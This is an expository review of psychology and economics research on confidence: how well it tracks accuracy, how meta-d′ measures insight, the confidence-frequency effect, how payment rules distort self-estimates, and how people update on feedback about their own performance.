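On misleading problems, confidence can almost entirely fail to track accuracy. *Biased but in Doubt* describes an experiment on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. Participants got 24% of the problems right when intuition pointed to the wrong answer, and 96% when it did not. Their confidence was only about 10% lower on the misleading problems. Confidence also dropped among the people who answered those problems incorrectly, so they seem to have faintly sensed that something was wrong.

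### Measuring insight apart from skill

Comparing people's resolution is hard because an easy task makes everyone's confidence look more informative. Someone who sees clearly can tell her right answers from her wrong ones more easily than someone who sees poorly, even if both are equally good at reflecting on what they see. Meta-d′, which McIntosh and colleagues used in their study of puzzle solvers, is meant to correct for this.

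Suppose a woman has to say whether a display contains more Xs or more Os. Each display leaves an impression, which we can treat as a number that tends to be above zero when there are more Xs and below zero when there are more Os. The impressions from each kind of display follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. If she answers "more Xs" when the impression is above zero and "more Os" when it is below, she is right 69% of the time when d′ is 1.

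The further her impression is from zero, the stronger the evidence, so the surer she should be of her answer. If she says "sure" whenever the impression is more than 1 away from zero, she will be sure of 45% of her right answers and 22% of her wrong ones. Given that cutoff and how well she sees, her confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better than this.

Suppose a man is right 69% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 1, and is sure of 38% of his right answers and 26% of his wrong ones. A person with perfect insight would show that pattern of confidence if her d′ were only 0.5, so the man's meta-d′ is 0.5. His ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is therefore also 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that his confidence was as informative as the model allows.

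In the review *Metacognition and Confidence*, Fleming (2024) explains that researchers prefer this ratio to a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy because the correlation also changes with how well people do the task and whether they tend to give high or low ratings. Fleming adds that later studies have challenged the idea that neither factor affects the ratio.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including these, on six existing datasets from visual tasks. To check that each measure detected insight at all, Rahnev altered a small share of the ratings, lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, with 3,000 answers per person, altering 2% of the ratings cut the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

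The measures differed more in how they responded to difficulty. Meta-d′ rose by about 2.5 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions, while the ratio fell by about 0.2. Rahnev concluded that no measure was perfect and that the ratio was still a good default. However, a ratio below 1 does not prove that people lost information between answering and rating, and mixing easy and hard questions can inflate the ratio. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (2024), the average ratio was 0.77 on a standard visual task and 0.97 on a shorter game based on that task.

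These measures need many answers. Rahnev calculated them separately from each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. The two results correlated at 0.86 on average with samples of 100 answers, but only 0.42 with samples of 50. Results from different days agreed even less. For the ratio, agreement was 0.42 with 400 answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person, and ideally 400 in studies that compare people. A 20-question quiz can therefore show whether a group has some insight, but it is a poor guide to which members have more.

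People's opinions of their own insight are a poor guide to how well they judge their answers. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025), people who rated themselves as good at monitoring their own thinking tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a reasoning test and a visual task.

### Are the people who are right also more confident?

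Even if each person is more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, the person who is right about a particular problem may not be surer than the person who is wrong. This difference in confidence between people can decide whose view prevails in a market or a committee. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, measured it on 15 problems that people are known to often get wrong, such as forecasting compound interest and judging whether past coin flips affect the next one.

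Online participants did all 15 tasks. The researchers paid them for one randomly chosen decision, at $5 or $10 per 100 points earned. In one group of 334 people, participants also stated the percentage chance that each decision was the best possible, with no extra pay for accurate estimates. Across the main groups, participants made the best decision 28% of the time.

Average confidence was 76% for the best decisions and 64% for the rest. Some of that 12-point difference is probably because people were more confident on the tasks that most people got right. Within a single task, the correlation between being right and being confident ranged from −0.13 to 0.39. If half the people get a task right and confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.39 means that those who got it right were about 20 points more confident on average than those who got it wrong, and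 a correlation of −0.13 means they were about 6 points less confident.

The correlation between confidence and being right was highest for the coin-flip task and lowest for a task about regression to the mean. It was negative in six of the 15 tasks, but clearly different from zero in only two of those six. Participants were overconfident on average in every task, so one could not tell from overconfidence alone whose answer to trust.

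People in other groups showed a similar pattern when they had money at stake, which matters because unpaid ratings may be careless. One group could bet up to 100 points on their own answers. Those who had made the best decision bet 65 points on average, compared with 47 for the rest. Other groups bid in an auction for a bonus that paid only if their answer was right, or voted on a committee's answer. Those who were right again bid and voted more.

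Betting, bidding and voting improved group results most on the tasks where confidence tracked accuracy best. The correlation across the 15 tasks was 0.76, even though the researchers measured the improvement and the link between confidence and accuracy in different people. A panel of 38 academics, mostly behavioural and experimental economists, overestimated how strong the link would be and underestimated how much it would vary between tasks.

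Tempting wrong answers may explain part of why confidence tracks accuracy better in some tasks than in others. In two tasks, about half of the responses clustered on one wrong answer, and people who were right and people who were wrong were almost equally confident. In three others, the wrong answers were more scattered, and the people who were right were more confident. Enke and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because they could compare only nine tasks this way. The pattern fits a finding, called the consensuality principle in *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge* (2025), that people are more confident in answers that many others also give, even when those answers are wrong.

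### Random error can look like overconfidence

A person's reported confidence may differ from what they privately believe because it is hard to put a number on a feeling. They might say 80% today and 70% tomorrow about the same answer. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this kind of error to explain why two lines of research disagreed. Studies that averaged people's estimates for each true probability found people too cautious, while studies that counted how often people were right at each level of confidence found them overconfident.

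Suppose Nina knows exactly how likely each of her answers is to be right. The chance is 60% for a third of them, 80% for another third and 100% for the rest. But each time she reports her confidence, the number is 20 points too high or too low at random, and the scale only runs from 50% to 100%.

| True chance, and Nina's private judgement | Confidence she reports | Average report |
|---|---|---|
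| 60% | 50% or 80% | 65% |
| 80% | 60% or 100% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% or 100% | 90% |

Nina's ratings can make her seem too cautious or overconfident, depending on how a researcher groups them. She gave an average rating of 90% to the answers that were certain to be right, which suggests she is too cautious. But half of the answers she rated 100% had only an 80% chance of being right, so just 90% of the answers with that rating are right, which suggests overconfidence. Error of this kind can also produce a hard-easy effect. Nina would be 5 points overconfident on a test made up only of questions she had a 60% chance of getting right, and 10 points underconfident on a test made up only of questions she was certain to get right.

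If Nina rated the same answers again, the ones she first rated at 100% would average 85%, because the errors that had pushed those ratings up would not all recur.

Random error probably can't explain all the overconfidence. On general knowledge, the Konstanz students averaged 67% confidence and got 53% of the questions right. If every answer had a 53% chance of being right, errors like Nina's would need to be about 30 points each way to raise average confidence to 67%. Errors that large would often push ratings below 50% if the scale went that low. In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 47 students a scale from 0% to 100%, and only 1.1% of their ratings fell below 50%. These students were still 14 points overconfident on general knowledge, compared with 16 points for students who used the shorter scale. This is not conclusive, because people may be reluctant to rate an answer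 they chose as probably wrong.

Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of the random-error account use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had originally set out to explain. The original claim was that people believe they know more than they do. In the random-error account, people's beliefs are right, but errors in reporting them make their confidence ratings look wrong.

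### Confident in each answer, doubtful about the total

After every 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked their students how many they thought they had got right. Average confidence is a forecast of the share right, so the two numbers should agree. But the students' estimates of the total were much lower than their average confidence implied, a difference Gigerenzer and colleagues call the confidence-frequency effect.

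They ran a second experiment with 97 new students and 210 new city questions. This time they told students explicitly that the percentage of answers they got right at each confidence level should match that level. The effect was still there. The figures below for this experiment come from the students who estimated their totals after every 50 questions.

| Questions | Share right | Average confidence | Estimated share right |
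|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 53% | 67% | 51% |
| Cities, first experiment | 72% | 71% | 53% |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 57% | 71% | 52% |
| Cities, second experiment | 75% | 79% | 64% |

On general knowledge questions, the students were overconfident about single answers but estimated their total number of correct answers almost accurately. On the city questions, their confidence in single answers was close to the truth, but they underestimated their total by 11 to 19 percentage points. At 50 cents per correct answer, a student in the first experiment would have expected about $13.30 from 50 city questions and earned about $17.90.

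Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. In their theory, people who don't know an answer look for a clue and take their confidence from how reliable the clue usually is. For example, of two large West German cities, the one with a team in the top football league had more inhabitants 91% of the time. A student who uses that clue and knows its record should be 91% confident. This works well on a random sample of city pairs, which is how the researchers chose their city questions. It works badly on a typical quiz, because quiz writers like questions on which the usual clues fail, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. (It's Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong.)

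According to the theory, students estimate how many questions they got right by thinking about how they usually do on similar tests. Because they are used to tricky quizzes, their estimates are realistic for general knowledge questions but too low for fairly chosen questions about cities.

The students' accurate estimates of their totals in the first experiment may have been luck. They got 19 points more right on the city questions than on general knowledge, but their estimates were only about 3 points higher. Perhaps they guessed about half for any set of questions, which happened to be close to their actual score on one set. In the second experiment, their estimates rose by 12 points between the two sets, so they noticed some of the difference.

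### Other explanations for the effect

The students could report confidence only between 50% and 100%, but could estimate a total anywhere from 0 to 50. If this difference in scales had caused the effect, the full scale from 0% to 100% should have lowered their confidence, and it did not.

Another possibility is that people have the same belief in mind when they rate confidence and when they count answers, but use numbers differently for each. If so, the gap between confidence and estimated totals should not depend on the length of the series. To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues had some students in the second experiment estimate their totals after every ten, five or two answers instead of every 50. The gap shrank from 19 points with 50 answers to 7 with two on general knowledge, and from 16 points to 3 on the city questions. The researchers' explanation is that people can remember how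 sure they felt about two answers but not about 50.

People might also leave out lucky guesses when they count their right answers. The students in the first experiment gave 29% of their answers a confidence rating of 50%, meaning that they were guessing. Giving themselves no credit for these answers would have lowered their estimated totals by about 15 percentage points, which is most of the gap. But when the researchers asked them at the end what share of their 50% answers were right, they said 50% on average. So even if they left out lucky guesses when they counted, they seemed to know that about half of their guesses would be right.

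That last set of questions makes the effect harder to interpret. The students estimated the share of answers they had got right at each confidence level, and together those estimates amount to 65% of all the answers. They had actually got 69% right. Their average confidence was about 70%, but their estimates after each block of 50 averaged only about 53%. Both kinds of estimate are about frequency, yet the estimates by confidence level were much closer to the students' confidence. The effect may therefore depend less on thinking in frequencies than on whether the question reminds people of how sure they felt.

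People also accept the inconsistency when someone points it out. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students thought some of the answers they had rated at 100% were wrong. In interviews, most of them explained they had been completely sure each time but knew a few would be wrong, without knowing which. On the probability scale they had agreed to use, someone who expects 7% of her "certain" answers to be wrong should rate each of them at 93%.

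### Does the effect hold up?

Later research partly supports the theory, which predicts little overconfidence when researchers don't choose tricky questions. The people in Nottingham judged which of two cities was larger after the researchers had dropped the misleading pairs, and their stated confidence was close to their success rate. However, Harvey's review found that some overconfidence remains even when researchers sample questions fairly, and Sieck (2007) cites experiments by Griffin and Tversky in 1992 as evidence that the choice of questions doesn't fully explain overconfidence.

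Gigerenzer and colleagues' test of their own explanation also has a weakness. To show that the overconfidence came from tricky questions and not from their subject, they chose 50 city questions that the students had found as hard as the general knowledge ones. The students were just as overconfident on these. But people will tend to look overconfident on questions chosen because they got them wrong under almost any theory, including one in which confidence is partly random.

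Estimates of totals are not always low. Grieco and Hogarth's participants overestimated their scores on hard multiple-choice tests, and so did Moore and Healy's on hard quizzes. The logic problems with and without ChatGPT allow a rough comparison between confidence in single answers and estimates of the total, if we treat confidence ratings out of 100 as probabilities. People who worked without AI had an average confidence of about 75% and thought they had solved 68% of the problems, a smaller confidence-frequency effect than in Konstanz. People who used ChatGPT averaged about 85% on both measures, so they showed no effect. Both groups had solved far fewer problems than they thought. Experience with tricky tests may have made people working alone more cautious about the total, but most people could not have had the same experience of taking such tests with an assistant.

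### The analysts who were 75% confident

The confidence-frequency effect may explain why the 14 data analysts in the bonus study rated their confidence in their answers at about 75 out of 100 but then estimated that they had earned 46% of the maximum bonus. They may have thought of particular charts they had read with some care when rating their confidence, and of how people usually do on difficult tests when estimating their earnings.

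An analyst who thought that five or six of the 12 answers were right, and that a right answer paid the full $2.50 and a wrong one nothing, would expect about $13.75, close to the actual average estimate of $13.86. This analyst would also be wrong about the payment rules, under which many imperfect answers earned something.

But the effect is probably too small to explain the whole difference. The analysts' two ratings were 29 points apart, compared with 16 to 19 points for the Konstanz students who judged 50 answers at a time. The analysts gave only 12 answers, and the effect shrinks in short series. The effect is also a difference between judgements of single answers and judgements of totals, and the analysts did not rate each answer but gave one overall confidence rating in the exit interview. If the effect did play a part, the analysts would have named a low number of right answers as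 well as a low sum of money, but the interviewer did not ask how many answers they thought they had got right.

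## Does paying for accuracy make self-estimates better?

Paying people to estimate their own performance accurately has rarely improved their estimates, and in several experiments it has made people more overconfident. Clark and Friesen's paid forecasts were no more accurate than unpaid ones, and the low scorers in Ehrlinger and colleagues' studies still overrated themselves when accuracy earned money. Economists nevertheless tend to distrust unpaid estimates, such as the 14 analysts' guesses about their bonus, and call them "cheap talk". Someone with no money at stake may not think hard, or may give whatever answer sounds best. But payment causes its own problems, because people respond to the payment rule as well as to the question.

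### How experimenters pay for beliefs

The simplest method is to pay a fixed sum for an exactly right guess. Participants understand it easily, but it shows only which score or rank they think most likely, not how sure they are. To measure that, many experimenters use a quadratic rule, like the one used to pay the data analysts for their yes/no answers. Suppose a woman states a probability r that she finished in the top half on a test. She earns $10 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if she did and $10 × (1 − r²) if she did not. If she believes her chance is 80% and says so, she earns either $9.60 or $3.60. Her expected payment is $8.40, which is higher than for any other answer.

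Most people dislike risk, however, and they can reduce it under this rule by answering closer to 50%. Suppose the value she puts on a sum of money is its square root, so an extra dollar matters more to her when she has less. She then chooses r to make this as large as possible:

0.8 × √[1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.2 × √(1 − r²)

Her best answer is about 74%, which pays $9.32 if she is right and $4.52 if she is wrong. Compared with reporting her actual belief of 80%, she gives up 28 cents if she is right to gain 92 cents if she is wrong, which lowers her average payment by less than 4 cents. By the same reasoning, she would report a belief of 90% as 83% and a belief of 20% as 26%. If she believes she is right 80% of the time but is actually right 74% of the time, her reports will look perfectly calibrated.

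Moore and Healy used a quadratic rule to pay for estimates in their quiz experiment. Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio* that risk aversion could therefore explain why the students' estimates were too high on hard quizzes and too low on easy ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because Grieco and Hogarth found the same pattern in guesses that earned nothing.

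Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing the stated probability with a lottery's. The woman states her chance of being in the top half, and a computer draws a number between 0% and 100%. If the number is below her answer, she wins a prize if she finished in the top half. If it is above her answer, she gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning the same prize. Suppose she believes her chance is 60%. If she says 80% and the computer draws 70%, she has a 60% chance when she could have had 70%. If she says 40% and the computer draws 50%, she has a 50% chance when she could have had 60%. Answering honestly gives her the best chance of the prize, whatever she feels about risk, because she either wins it or gets nothing.

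The penalty for exaggerating is small. A participant who says 80% when she believes 60% lowers her chance of winning by two percentage points, an expected loss of 20 cents on a $10 prize.

The binarised scoring rule also deals with risk, by paying in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. Under the quadratic version, a participant who reports an 80% chance of having finished in the top half gets a 96% chance of the prize if she did and a 36% chance if she did not. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested this rule and found that over 40% of reports were wrong. Although the rule rewards honesty in theory, participants who knew how it worked were less truthful than those who did not, and their errors tended towards the middle of the scale.

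### Reasons to give a different answer

People paid for accurate forecasts of their own performance may fail on purpose to make the forecast come true, the risk that Clark and Friesen guarded against. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, give the example of someone who has to learn a list of words and predict which ones they will remember. They could memorise only the first six, rate those at 100% and the rest at 0%, and collect the full reward for accuracy without having judged their memory.

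At least a few people seem to do badly on purpose to make a low forecast come true. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, excluded four of 373 students because they predicted that they would finish in the bottom tenth and then scored well below chance. Right answers earned tickets for a prize draw, but these students apparently preferred the sure money for an accurate forecast.

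Paying for accuracy may sometimes appear to improve self-estimates because participants deliberately perform worse to match them. Bröder and colleagues describe an experiment by Hasselhorn and others in which 80 people predicted how many words they would recall from each of 12 lists. Predictions were 22% too low without payment for accuracy and 15% too low with it, but participants could have improved their accuracy by holding back words they remembered. In two studies of real exams, paying students for accurate estimates reduced overconfidence because their exam results improved, not because they lowered their estimates.

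People may also prefer to be paid for their own performance rather than by luck. Under the matching method, stating a higher probability makes the prize more likely to depend on their own result, which gives people with this preference a reason to exaggerate. To measure the effect, *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* asked 313 students in Amsterdam for their chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. One group had the usual choice between betting on themselves and a lottery. For the other group, the lottery paid only if the student had also succeeded in a randomly chosen round of an earlier memory task, so they could win only by performing well on one of the tasks. The lottery's odds were adjusted to compensate.

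The average stated chance was 66% in the first group and 62% in the second. Accurate beliefs would have averaged 50%, so at least a quarter of the apparent overconfidence in the first group came from something other than belief. The evidence is fairly weak, because in the whole sample a difference this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. That figure fell to 3% in an unplanned analysis that left out students for whom the second method did not reward honesty. The size of the exaggeration is also uncertain, since this 2019 version of the work put it at 7% and a later version at 18%.

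In a second experiment with 196 students, some bet on having finished in the bottom half. They disliked being paid for doing badly about as much as others liked being paid for doing well. The binarised rule sometimes pays people for failing, so the researchers conclude that it also pushes reports upwards.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) measured how much people will pay to depend on themselves. Students at the University of Delaware stated their chances of answering some quiz questions correctly, and a partner's chances of answering others. They then chose whether to receive $20 for a correct answer of their own or for a correct answer by their partner. They bet on themselves in 59.9% of 813 choices. They would have done so in 56.3% if they had always picked the answer they rated more likely to be right, and in about 50% if their beliefs had also been accurate.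 Overconfidence explains roughly two thirds of the excess over 50%, and a preference for control the rest. On average, the choices implied that students would give up $0.62 to $1.19 in expected earnings to depend on themselves.

Finally, people may overstate their performance to look good. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* describes an experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann in which people judged whether they had done better than average on a quiz. Those who had to give their answer aloud in front of others rated themselves more highly than those who only typed it. Money for accuracy might reduce such boasting, but only if people value the reward more than making a good impression.

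### What happened when researchers paid

Neyse and colleagues gave 285 students in Kiel a test of seven problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of the students earned €0.50 for each right answer and €2 for each correct guess about their own score and the group's average. They learned about the payment for guesses only after finishing the test, so they had no reason to fail on purpose.

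| | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 4.24 | 5.44 | +1.20 |
| Unpaid | 4.04 | 5.18 | +1.14 |
| Paid | 4.46 | 5.74 | +1.28 |

Payment raised both scores and estimates. Overestimation increased slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The paid students earned an average of €2.23 from the test and believed they had earned €2.87. Because the same students were paid for both their answers and their estimates, the experiment can't separate the two effects. Perhaps payment for answers made them work harder and feel more confident, while payment for estimates made them more careful.

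The study by Muthukrishna and colleagues isolates the effect of paying for accurate self-estimates, because everyone had the same reward for right answers. Students in Canada, Hong Kong and Japan took a maths test and a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. Before and after each test, they spread ten coins across the deciles of the group to show where they thought they would rank. Half used real coins worth about a dollar each, and kept those they had placed on the correct decile in one of the four estimates, chosen at random. The other half used worthless tokens.

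The table gives the estimated gap between predicted and actual rank before the emotion test, in percentile points.

| Group | People | With tokens | With coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Canadian | 66 | +10.5 | +13.7 |
| East Asian Canadian | 63 | +11.1 | +10.9 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | 109 | +6.3 | +10.1 |
| Japanese | 81 | −2.5 | +8.9 |

The only statistically significant change was an increase in overplacement among the Japanese students, partly because they did worse on the emotion test when playing for coins while their predictions barely changed. In all four groups, people put about one coin in ten on the correct tenth, roughly the same as if they had spread the coins evenly, and using real money did not improve their accuracy.

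The coin method is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a student thinks she has a 30% chance of being in one tenth, 20% for each of two others and 10% for each of three more. Placing her coins in those proportions would earn her $2 on average, while putting all ten on the likeliest tenth would earn $3. The Hong Kong students spread real coins clearly more widely than tokens, which could therefore reflect caution with money, uncertainty about their rank or both.

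Bröder and colleagues tested the effect of paying people for accurate predictions of their own memory. In two experiments with 128 and 129 people, mostly students, participants saw 60 words for three seconds each and stated their chance of recalling each one later. Everyone earned 5 cents for the first word they recalled, 6 for the second, 7 for the third and so on. Half of them could also win or lose up to 5 cents per word for the accuracy of their prediction. Recalling a word they had rated at 0% turned a 5-cent gain for accuracy into a 5-cent loss, but from the seventh word onwards the payment for recall more than made up for this. Participants recalled over 20 words on average, so failing on purpose made no financial sense.

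In the first experiment, average predictions of recall were 38% without payment for accuracy and 50% with it. In the second, they were 44% and 53%. Payment did not change how many words people recalled, so it made well-calibrated people overconfident, by 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 9 in the second. Paid participants were somewhat better at telling which words they would remember in the first experiment, but this result did not replicate in the second. They were as likely as unpaid participants to think, wrongly, that words in larger type would be easier to remember.

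The payment rule encouraged people to exaggerate in both directions. Someone who thought she had a 60% chance of recalling a word would gain an average of 0.2 cents by saying so and 1 cent by saying 100%, while the best answer for any word with less than an even chance was 0%. Bröder and colleagues chose the rule because participants could easily understand it. The unpaid groups' average predictions were below 50%, so exaggeration alone would probably have lowered the average rather than raised it.

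A more likely explanation is that the prospect of winning money makes people optimistic. According to Bröder and colleagues, Lebreton and others found in several experiments that rewards for accurate confidence ratings raised confidence without improving people's answers, and that larger rewards raised it more. When participants could lose money for inaccurate ratings, their overconfidence fell somewhat. Lebreton's group suggest that people take the good or bad feeling from a possible win or loss as a sign of how well they are doing. Similarly, Meloy and others found that paying people for accurate 90% ranges put them in a better mood, and their ranges contained the truth less often. However, Bröder and colleagues' participants could also lose money, and their confidence still rose.

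Another, simpler reason payment does so little is that trying harder helps only if people have information they haven't used. Bröder and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya that offered people about a month's income for right answers to standard reasoning problems. Participants took longer over the problems but were only slightly more accurate. People who give the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem don't know it is wrong, and paying them to estimate their score accurately doesn't give them that information.

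### Choosing how to be paid

Researchers can also infer beliefs from choices between pay schemes, as in the vote that Protte reran. In the 2005 original, Hoelzl and Rustichini had small groups vote on whether a bonus should go to the half who did better on a vocabulary test or to anyone who rolled a 4, 5 or 6 on a die. They varied whether the test was easy or hard and whether the bonus was real or imaginary.

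Most people voted for the test in three of the four conditions. When the test was hard and the money was real, only 39% did, which Hoelzl and Rustichini took as a sign of underplacement. Participants in that condition also expected to score about 12% less than the group average, which fits this interpretation.

Protte argued that the test and the dice differed in more than the odds of winning. Exactly half of the group wins under the test, but any number can win with dice, so a generous voter might choose the dice to give more people a chance. Protte therefore ran two versions online, one with an independent chance for each person and one that drew exactly 50 winners out of 100. The votes were similar, with about 74% choosing the test in the first version and 72% in the second.

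These results don't show that the original finding was wrong. Protte's participants got 12.8 out of 20 questions right on average, compared with about 7 on the original hard test and 16 on the easy one. They also compared themselves with 99 strangers online rather than with a small group in the same room.

Protte's data show that a vote can be a poor guide to an individual's beliefs. Of the 98 people who predicted that they would do no better than average, 40 voted for the test, and 22 of the 174 who expected to beat the average voted for the lottery. When asked why, 26% of test voters said that bonuses should reward merit and 17% said that they wanted control over the outcome, while 22% of lottery voters said that everyone should have an equal chance.

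Owens and colleagues used their estimate of the preference for control to reinterpret the original votes. In the condition with an easy test and real money, 63% voted for the test, 13 percentage points above half. They estimated that between 4.4 and 7.5 of those points could reflect a wish for control instead of overconfidence. In the hard condition, where 39% voted for the test, the same adjustment would suggest even more underplacement, unless people avoided the test because they disliked not knowing their odds.

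Researchers can learn more about people's beliefs from their choices when they also know which option would have paid better. Larkin and Leider (2011), in *Incentive Schemes, Sorting and Behavioral Biases of Employees*, measured people's skill at multiplication and then let them choose between a piece rate and a scheme that paid more per answer as they solved more. They tailored the second scheme to each person so that anyone who expected to perform as before would expect to earn slightly more with the piece rate. Highly overconfident people were 45 percentage points more likely to choose the accelerating scheme when it was the wrong choice, which cost them 15% of their pay in those rounds. People assigned to that scheme performed just as well as those who chose it, so the choice did not pay off through extra effort.

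Larkin and Leider mention a survey of software salespeople with similar accelerating commissions. On average, respondents expected to earn nearly eight times as much commission in a year as salespeople there actually earned. Nobody paid them for accurate answers, but the multiplication experiment suggests that people also act on beliefs like these when doing so costs them money.

Overconfident people may also accept worse offers. Suppose two workers will each solve seven problems for $1 per problem plus a fixed sum, and neither will work for less than $10. One expects to solve nine, so he accepts a fixed sum of $1 and earns $8. The other expects to solve five, so she insists on $5 and earns $12. In *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs*, Sautmann (2011) ran an experiment in which some participants acted as employers and made offers to others. Overconfident workers accepted lower expected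 pay than underconfident ones, and employers adjusted their offers accordingly.

Such comparisons could still reflect other differences between confident and unconfident people. Barron and Gravert addressed this in *Confidence and Career Choices* (2022) by raising some participants' confidence. Those participants became more likely to choose pay that depended heavily on ability, which hurt those with low ability.

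### When an estimate can count as a belief

An estimate is most likely to reflect a real belief if people give it after the task, in private, about something simple such as their score, and can't gain by giving a different number. Payment matters less than these conditions. In the study by Muthukrishna and colleagues, students who had placed their coins or tokens also stated the percentile they expected, without payment for that answer. The two answers correlated at between 0.94 and 0.97, though students may have wanted to be consistent. Their stated certainty was only weakly related to how widely they had spread the coins, so it is harder to interpret than their stated rank.

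Knowing which way payment might have distorted people's answers helps in interpreting them. The matching method tends to push up people's stated chances of doing well, so if they still look underconfident, they probably are. Under a quadratic scoring rule, dislike of risk pulls answers towards 50%, so people who say 90% and are right 70% of the time are probably at least as overconfident as they look.

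The analysts estimated their bonuses after the task and gained nothing by guessing low. The lack of payment for accuracy is therefore not a strong reason to doubt that their estimates were sincere, although they did not answer in private.

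## Does feedback close the gap?

Telling people how they did usually makes them more accurate about that result, but it improves their accuracy about the next one much less. The 14 analysts got no feedback, so their low guesses are not evidence of whether feedback works. Researchers have mostly studied the opposite case, in which people overestimate their performance and then see evidence that they did worse.

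### A true score with luck added

Grossman and Owens (2010), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, gave people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the same ten puzzles from a book of Mensa quizzes. One randomly chosen puzzle paid $5 if answered correctly, so each right answer was worth 50 cents on average. Participants in half of the sessions estimated their own score, while those in the other half estimated the score of a randomly chosen person in the room.

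Participants stated their beliefs before the quiz, after the quiz and after feedback. Each time, they spread percentage points over the possible scores for pay, as Moore and Healy's students did. The feedback was a number on a slip of paper, equal to the score they were estimating plus −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely. Participants knew this, so a slip showing 5 meant the score was from 3 to 7.

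On average, participants got about five questions right. Those judging themselves guessed 1.40 too high before the quiz, 1.14 too high after it and 0.67 too high after seeing the feedback slip. These errors were worth 70, 57 and 34 cents. Those judging someone else guessed 0.47 too high before the quiz, 0.23 too low after it and almost exactly right after feedback. Individual errors were much larger than these averages. Straight after the quiz, people typically misjudged another person's score by about 3.4 questions and their own by about 2.5.

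People judging themselves also thought that their slips had understated their scores, by 0.65 on average. People can believe this even if they reason correctly. Suppose a woman got 5 right but thinks she got 5, 6, 7 or 8, with chances of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Her average estimate is 6.5. Her slip shows 5, which tells her only that she did not get 8. Her chances for 5, 6 and 7 become 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, and her average estimate falls to about 6.1. She has used the evidence correctly but still believes the slip was about one question too low.

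Grossman and Owens compared participants' beliefs with those predicted by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Under the rule, people judging themselves should have thought their slips were 0.43 too low, and they thought the slips were 0.39 too low. They therefore processed the feedback well, and most of the remaining error came from their prior beliefs.

That comparison leaves out the most stubborn participants. In 12 of the 90 cases, participants had assigned zero probability to every score their slip allowed, so Bayes' rule could not be used to calculate what they should believe next. On average, they had scored 3.25, estimated 6.43 before seeing their slips, and received slips showing 2.42. Afterwards their average estimate was 4.75, which is 2.33 above the average slip, though no score could be more than 2 above its slip.

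### Starting again on the second quiz

Participants then repeated the steps with new questions of the same kind, before learning their exact score on the first quiz. The table shows how far the average estimate was above or below the true score.

| When people estimated | Own score, first quiz | Own score, second quiz | Another's score, first quiz | Another's score, second quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
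| Before the quiz | +1.57 | +1.18 | +0.88 | −0.02 |
| After the quiz | +1.18 | +1.08 | −0.19 | −0.28 |
| After feedback | +0.68 | +0.65 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

Feedback had reduced the error on the first quiz to 0.68, but people overestimated themselves by 1.18 at the start of the second quiz. Forecasts of other people's scores, however, became accurate on average. Grossman and Owens conclude that people used the feedback to learn about their result but not about their ability. Someone who expected 7 and learns that she got about 5 can attribute the lower score to that day's questions and expect 7 again next time.

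The evidence for this reading is suggestive but weak. About 0.4 of the 0.9-question improvement carried over to the second quiz, but each average has a standard error of about a third of a question, so the true carry-over could be anything from none to nearly all. One vague number may also be too little feedback to learn from, although Moore and Healy's students did not learn to estimate better over 18 quizzes either.

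### Do people discount bad news?

Grossman and Owens found no clear difference between people's responses to good and bad news about themselves, but two well-known experiments did. In one, *Managing Self-Confidence* (2011), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues tracked the beliefs of 656 undergraduates about how they had done on an IQ test compared with others. After receiving clues that were sometimes wrong, the students gave good news more weight than bad and changed their beliefs too little in response to either.

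People who give feedback too little weight, and discount bad news more than good, become overconfident even when the news is balanced. Suppose a student thinks she has an even chance of being in the top half, and each clue is right two times out of three. A good clue should double her odds and a bad one should halve them, so two of each should leave her at 50%. If she gives good clues 80% of their proper weight and bad clues 50%, she will end up at about 60%. With a $10 bonus for the top half, she would expect $6 instead of $5.

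Eil and Rao (2011) studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*. People revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news, but after bad news they took too little account of the strength of the evidence and became reluctant to learn more. Möbius and colleagues also found that many students did not want information about their ability, and that less confident people were more likely to avoid it, so they may never see feedback that could correct their beliefs.

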